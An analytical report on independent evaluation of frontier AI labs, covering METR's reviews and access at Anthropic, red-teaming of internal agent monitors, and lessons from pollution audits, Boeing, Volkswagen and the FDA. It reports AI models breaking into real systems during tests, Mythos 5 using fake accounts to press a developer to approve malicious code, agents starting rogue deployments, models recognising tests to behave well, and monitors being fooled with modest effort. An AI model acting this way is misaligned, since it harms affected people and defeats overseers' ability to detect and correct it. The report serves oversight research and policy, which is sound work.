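Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in his September call for pacing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. But Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

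### Reviewing four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

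METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

Some of the best evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), playing the part of a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the company's monitors. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it took only modest effort to disable or fool them. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the AI models of the time would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

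The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements, but they could redact their own non-public information and withdraw without anyone announcing it. Withdrawals could bias the results of such projects, because the companies with the worst findings have the most reason to leave. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It admits that its need for good working relationships affected such decisions.

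### Tests before release

Reviewing a company's arguments is different from testing a new model before its release, which METR does under tighter limits.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on a little more evidence that Anthropic had shared, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

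For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access, half of what the European code of practice considers appropriate. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) combined its own tests with Anthropic's information and concluded that the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic could review and edit both of METR's summaries.

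As models pass the hardest tests available, METR needs more information from the developer to judge them. Relying on that information makes its pre-release judgements better informed but less independent. METR could rely more on its own tests if it had harder ones, but those take time to build, and models may soon pass them too.

### Faults that developers could fix

Outside testers have found weaknesses that developers then fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Britain's AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes.

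When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve, and asked outsiders to review these tests. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat the tests, so the reviewers examined the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its training procedure in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. This kind of review can be much cheaper than repeating the experiments, but it relies on the developer to run them honestly.

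METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Sometimes preparing for a review is enough to uncover a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while gathering records for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January 2026. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious.

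The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model METR reviewed in March. METR had been more confident in its conclusion partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The January break-in doesn't contradict that record, because it happened in a test. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, so the absence of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seemed.

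### How much work the reviews took

The November assessment took 2.5 full-time people 78 days:

$$2.5 \times \frac{78}{30.4} \approx 6.4 \text{ person-months}$$

The labour figures for the other reviews are guesses. If the equivalent of one or two people worked full-time throughout the March and May reviews, those took about 3 to 5 person-months together. The October review had three authors, and if each spent one to three weeks on it, that adds 1 or 2. The work of the researcher who tested Anthropic's monitors adds 0.7. The total is roughly 10 to 15 person-months, excluding the pre-release tests and the rest of the four-company report.

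METR's review effort was tiny compared with Anthropic, which has thousands of employees. If Anthropic has 3,000, it had 1,200 employees for every full-time METR reviewer during the November assessment. Its product engineers spent an estimated 25 person-years on security and related work in the spring, at least 20 times the labour that went into METR's reviews.

At an assumed \$400,000 per person per year, 15 person-months cost \$500,000. Anthropic's staff also had to answer questions, sit for interviews and decide what to redact, which could easily have cost as much again. The total would still be far below the \$4 million to \$15 million of computing time that OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

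Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the November assessment but didn't pay METR, so METR's donors covered most of the cost of the reviewers' time. This part of the alignment tax was close to zero for Anthropic. OpenAI's offer to pay its testers puts more of the cost on the developer, but also gives the testers a financial reason to please the developer.

A shortage of reviewers may be a bigger obstacle than money. Placing six people inside each of five developers would take 30 of METR's about 35 employees. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering their quality as one of the most urgent challenges.

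### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority.

The objection about independence is partly about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received \$10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects the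 money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

METR's published work is some evidence against this objection. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't have called its evidence inadequate in May and again in October, or announced that it had redacted most of the key evidence in November. But in all of these reviews METR criticised the reasoning and then agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would say this if the risk was low, but a timid one would say it regardless, so the verdicts don't show how independent METR is. One member of the November team received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

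Gyges is right that 35 people can't watch everything a company of thousands does, but they can still be useful. One person found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Reviewers can also use AI to read more records than they could alone. Bot Mutiny says that METR used most of its free access in the November assessment for data analysis. But if that meant using Claude to analyse evidence about Claude, the reviewer may have shared some of the blind spots it was looking for.

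The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The concern is a practical one, since Anthropic has already dropped the check on computing power. METR can publish what happened, as it did then, but it can't compel Anthropic to provide the data.

Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). A contract or law that guaranteed access would answer much of Gyges's third objection without requiring more reviewers, but it wouldn't address the first two.

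### Auditing before anyone agrees what to measure

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, values outside audits but worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety. Auditors need clear claims and settled ways to test them, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

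Cotra therefore wants outsiders to act more like scientists than auditors, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the reviewers had done a good job.

This is a strong argument against treating a favourable review as proof of safety. But outsiders can verify many useful facts without a science of alignment. METR didn't need one to notice that an employee hadn't answered a survey question, or that Anthropic's private estimate was closer to 2 than its public wording suggested. It could also have checked how computing power was split without one, although someone would have had to decide which research counted as safety research.

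Cotra's alternative also depends on the developer's permission. She accepts that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible, but thinks METR's report on Hugging Face came fairly close to it. The November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, was much less open, because the most informative evidence was also the most commercially sensitive. Outside reviewers are most valuable for evidence that a company can't publish, which other scientists therefore can't check.

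### Models that recognise tests

Better access to a model doesn't help much if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. METR considered it a major weakness that Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4.6 relied on artificial scenarios without an in-depth analysis of whether the model recognised them. In its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

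A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test catches 80% of models that do and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

Suppose a dangerous model recognises the test three-quarters of the time and behaves well when it does. The test then catches only 20% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 8.2%. Running the same test again may not help, because the model would probably recognise it again.

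Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training could explain the improvement, as could greater awareness of being evaluated. Outside reviewers couldn't tell which explanation is right from a test alone, because both would produce the same good behaviour.

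A developer may train a model, even accidentally, on tasks that resemble its own tests, but an outside reviewer can avoid this problem by keeping its tests secret. Reviewers can also look in the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test, or study records of its ordinary work instead. Both of these approaches require deeper access, which most reviewers still lack.

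Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Claude may have attacked real systems partly because it thought they weren't real. A reviewer who saw only Claude's actions could easily overestimate its willingness to cause harm, so reviewers need the full record, including what the testers told Claude.

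## Evidence from other industries on independent inspection

Outside review of AI developers is too new for anyone to know how much harm it prevents. Factories, aircraft, cars and medicines have been inspected for much longer, and factory inspection has been studied in a randomised experiment.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the state regulator. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that these readings were unreliable, despite safeguards that are strict on paper. Auditors need certification, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for false reports.

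Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system. They worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly chose 233 of them for the new rules. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
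- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about \$900), whatever the readings were.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the re-checks found 59%. The auditors had placed 73% of plants at 75 to 100% of the limit, where a false reading is less likely to attract attention, compared with 19% in the re-checks.

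Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). This result is less certain than the one on honest reporting, because part of it comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which face the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

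#### What the experiment isolates

The experiment measures the effect of the terms on which auditors work, not the benefit of having an audit at all, because both groups of plants were subject to outside audits. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The difference therefore can't be due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

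Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. The parts probably also depend on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and one who wants to be rehired still gains from being lenient if plants can switch to a more lenient auditor next year.

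Honest audits cost more. Plants under the old rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. If a re-check costs as much as an audit, re-checking a fifth of audits adds 9,000 rupees to the 45,000 fee, for a total of 54,000 (about \$1,080) per plant per year. That is 2.25 times the old price, but the regulator considered the old audits useless for enforcement.

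Money raised for the study paid for the central pool, so the experiment doesn't show how plants would react if they had to pay for it themselves. A regulator could charge every plant a fixed levy and pay the auditors from that, so that plants would pay for the audits without being able to reward an auditor for a favourable report.

The same arrangement could work for AI developers, but it would address only part of the problem. METR already refuses cash from AI companies, but developers still decide whether to give it access and what it sees. Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can review a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single risk.

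Evidence from other markets also suggests that payment matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Yet in 2013 they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. An effective remedy may therefore go unused for a long time, perhaps because audited companies prefer the existing system.

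### Boeing 737 MAX

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every aircraft design but doesn't have enough staff to do all the work, so the law lets it authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who are supposed to represent the FAA.

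The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the FAA delegated certification tasks for a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet to Boeing itself. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%).

The fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX was in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

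Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about parts of the problem for years:

- **2012:** A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
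- **2013:** One representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The meeting's minutes warned that calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training.
- **2015:** One representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.
- **2016:** One representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing didn't deal with them properly, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.

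Boeing's checkers noticed the danger, but the information didn't reach anyone who could refuse to certify the aircraft. In several cases, no rule required the checkers to report it. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that the representatives were independent enough.

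The Boeing case is much weaker causal evidence than the Gujarat experiment. The FAA has delegated checks for more than 50 years, during which flying became far safer, so one disaster doesn't show that delegation usually makes aircraft more dangerous. Moving the decision to a government agency also doesn't guarantee independence, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing.

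The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing about \$20 billion, according to Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*. In 2012, Boeing had cut 2,000 hours of tests on the aircraft's electronics and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of flight-test support and simulator work. Even at an assumed \$1,000 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost \$13 million. The work would have paid for itself if it had even a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing the crashes.

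But there is no evidence that those hours would have exposed the flaw. Boeing's staff already knew a good deal about it, so a duty to tell the FAA might have helped more than extra testing and would have cost almost nothing. OpenAI's staff likewise had warnings weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Requiring AI developers to report such warnings to an outside body would cost much less than a full review, but it would work only if employees recognised the danger and felt safe reporting it.

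### Volkswagen

Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen's diesel cars met the emissions limits in official laboratory tests because their software detected when a test was under way and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reports that roughly 482,000 affected cars were sold in the United States from 2008 onwards.

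Outsiders found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, noticed something odd in European test data and commissioned a study from West Virginia University. JD Supra reports that the study found significantly higher emissions from two Volkswagen diesels in actual use. The EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, then investigated and uncovered the software. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the researchers with raising the first questions.

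The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015 of using software to cheat emissions tests. A week later, it told all car manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015).

A standard test lets a regulator compare all cars fairly, but it also lets the manufacturer know exactly what the car has to pass. Measurements on two Volkswagen cars in ordinary use revealed an emissions fraud that official tests had missed for about six years. The researchers succeeded partly because they were independent of Volkswagen, but mostly because they tested the cars in conditions the cheating software didn't recognise. The EPA's tests had missed the fraud even though the agency was also independent of Volkswagen.

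The researchers also didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get hold of a car and drive it. Outsiders can test a public AI model in much the same way, but they need the developer's permission to test a model that is only used internally.

Observing an AI model in ordinary use is the closest equivalent to a road test, but it could be far more expensive. A car with this software pollutes on every normal trip, so a short drive is enough to catch it. If a model does something seriously wrong only once in a million uses, a reviewer would have to check millions of records to have a good chance of seeing it. The reviewer would also have to recognise the misbehaviour, which may be harder than reading an exhaust meter.

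### Drug approval before and after user fees

A pharmaceutical company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. By the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to deadlines for its decisions.

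The US General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA still required evidence of safety and effectiveness, so a shortage of reviewers, rather than the review itself, may have caused as much as half of the original wait. That is probably an overestimate, because companies may also have submitted better applications, and the deadlines may have made reviewers less careful.

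Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues reported in 2003 that drug approval times depended on how many staff the FDA had, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for them. This suggests that governments could shorten the wait without relying on industry fees.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The General Accounting Office found that companies later withdrew, for safety reasons, about 3% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees began and about 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. That difference could easily be chance, because only a few hundred drugs were approved in total. In 2008 Carpenter and two other colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it is evidence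 against rushing to meet a deadline, but not against hiring more reviewers.

Drug companies pay these fees whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and they can't choose who reviews it. In both respects the system resembles the central pool in Gujarat. However, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after negotiations between the FDA and the industry, so the companies still have some influence over the agency that judges them.

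When the FDA is short of reviewers, companies wait longer, because the agency can keep a drug off the market until it finishes its review. A shortage of reviewers at METR makes its reviews shorter and shallower instead, because METR can't stop an AI developer from releasing a model. Hiring more AI reviewers might therefore improve the checks without saving developers any time. If a law made developers wait for a verdict, the delay would depend much more on the number of reviewers.

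### Oversight that arrives after a disaster

Brundage and colleagues point out that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor record in many industries. Outside scrutiny in those industries often came only after serious harm. The United States began requiring evidence that drugs were safe before they went on sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. It added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries. In 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies.

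This history suggests that companies and governments rarely pay for strict inspection until after a disaster. It is weaker evidence that inspection would have prevented those disasters. Failures like Boeing's and Volkswagen's also become famous, while inspections that prevent accidents go unnoticed, so a list of scandals can make existing checks look worse than they are.

Laws written after a scandal may also leave the main incentive in place. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2002 three former heads of the US financial regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them.

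Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI without waiting for a disaster. Such a body could repeat a sample of each reviewer's work, as the re-checks did in Gujarat, and withdraw accreditation from careless reviewers. This would add to the cost of verification, but Gujarat's experience suggests that unchecked audits can be close to worthless.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

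Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with a fixed legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of soot and dust per cubic metre. Re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about 10 days later. If the re-checkers' figures were consistently much higher, the auditor was probably careless or lying. AI reviewers have no such limit for the risk that a model escapes human control. Two honest teams could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, and nobody can pay reviewers for accuracy without a way to find out which team was right.

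Re-checks could still work for narrower claims about AI. A second team could check whether a developer's monitor covered every training run, or test the monitor with planted examples of misbehaviour. These claims matter less than whether a model is safe overall, but a developer's case for safety often depends on them.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of a design the FAA first certified in 1967, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 about three months apart. If a review took as long as drug approval did in 2001, the model would be several versions out of date by the time it finished. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding to expire when those stop being true. Developers would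 then have to pay for checks continually, although automation could make many of them cheap.

Harm is easier to measure in older industries than in AI. Duflo and colleagues could sample air and water to test whether honest audits reduced pollution, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a review prevented. Researchers could run a similar experiment on more common problems, such as security flaws or successful jailbreaks. The results might not apply to rare disasters, which could have different causes.

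Gujarat's plants also had a reason to respond to bad readings. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had ordered the water or electricity cut off at about 10% of them. METR can't penalise AI developers, so more truthful reviews might change their behaviour less than they changed the plants', unless governments or customers act on the findings.

Some AI models recognise tests, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. Plant managers in Gujarat knew when an auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but unannounced visits solved that problem. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the official test, and an investigator can search a car's software for those instructions. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so punishing fraud wouldn't be enough to prevent this. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to find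 and remove the ability. Reviewers can make their tests more realistic, but they may have to do so again for each new model, and the cost could keep rising as models get better at recognising tests.

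## What AI staff, experts and companies say about paying the cost

Most AI developers can still choose whether to have an auditor, unlike the plants in Gujarat, which the state could force to accept one. Whether AI developers are audited therefore depends largely on what their leaders and staff are willing to pay for.

### A survey without prices

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, 2023). Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models.

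Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, support among everyone invited would still have been about 54%. But the researchers chose whom to invite, so the survey's result may not hold for AI researchers in general.

On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 statements, but agreeing was easy because they didn't have to consider any trade-offs. They didn't have to say, for example, whether an audit was worth a month's delay, or whether they would still want one if a rival skipped its own. A developer that commissions an audit also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

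### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the number soon reached 1,224. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Leike, who now works at Anthropic.

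The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down now, say what should trigger a slowdown, or propose who should pay for one. They mentioned stronger oversight only as one possible use of the extra time a slowdown would give, and didn't mention audits. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

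OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit the company to doing anything before then.

Support varied a lot between companies. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask from the first evening, which compares signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
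|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are a poor measure of opinion, because staff who didn't sign may have agreed with the statement, missed it, or worried about their jobs. Mowshowitz also noticed that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. In a race, companies that don't want to slow down matter at least as much as those that do.

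Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to advanced AI, criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He also asked how oversight would solve the problem, since watching a dangerous system doesn't make it safe. Mowshowitz thinks the wording had to be vague to get so many signatures.

These employees gave up little by signing, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept a slower company or a smaller bonus. It is better evidence of why they don't expect their employers to act alone. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals, and that the companies want a neutral body to verify that everyone is slowing down. People in such a race are describing the same problem that arises in the two-developer race.

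### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14 days

Amodei went further than the statement in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of AI and that the Hugging Face incident had shown him what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

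Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators ongoing access, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He said that parts of the second raise legal problems and need government support.

Outside checks are central to this plan. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

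*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the AI race. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive made the proposal. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to work out the details, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

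*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally, says Amodei is unwilling to wait longer without guarantees that competitors will too. If Häggström is right, Anthropic is willing to wait only about a fifth as long on its own as it recommends for everyone.

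Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). These choices are better evidence than an essay because a company under commercial pressure would normally avoid them, although Anthropic can reverse them whenever it likes.

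### What the companies have lobbied for

In 2024, OpenAI deserved its reputation for resisting mandatory audits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. In a letter to the bill's author, he argued that the federal government should make such rules. The governor vetoed the bill that year.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also opposed SB 53, the weaker law that followed. But SB 53 didn't require outside audits, so opposing it isn't the same as opposing outside audits. In New York, legislators passed an audit requirement that was removed after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). That by itself doesn't show that OpenAI was involved.

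By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had changed its position and backed an audit requirement. Illinois passed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Much of the technology industry fought the bill, but NYU Stern says that Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, which surprised Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of the company. The endorsement came before the Hugging Face incident became public, so embarrassment over the incident can't be the reason for it.

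Politico gives a strategic explanation. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was trying to set national policy one state at a time, a plan he called "reverse federalism". After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September it supported parts of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed such a federal requirement.

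In April, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the bill would give developers "near total protection from liability" in exchange for very little.

A company could sensibly want both audits and limited liability, because an audit has a small, predictable cost while a catastrophe could bankrupt the company. But trading liability for audits would be bad for the public, because liability gives a developer a reason to fix what an auditor finds and to look for faults the auditor missed. Amodei opposes this trade in his November essay, writing that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

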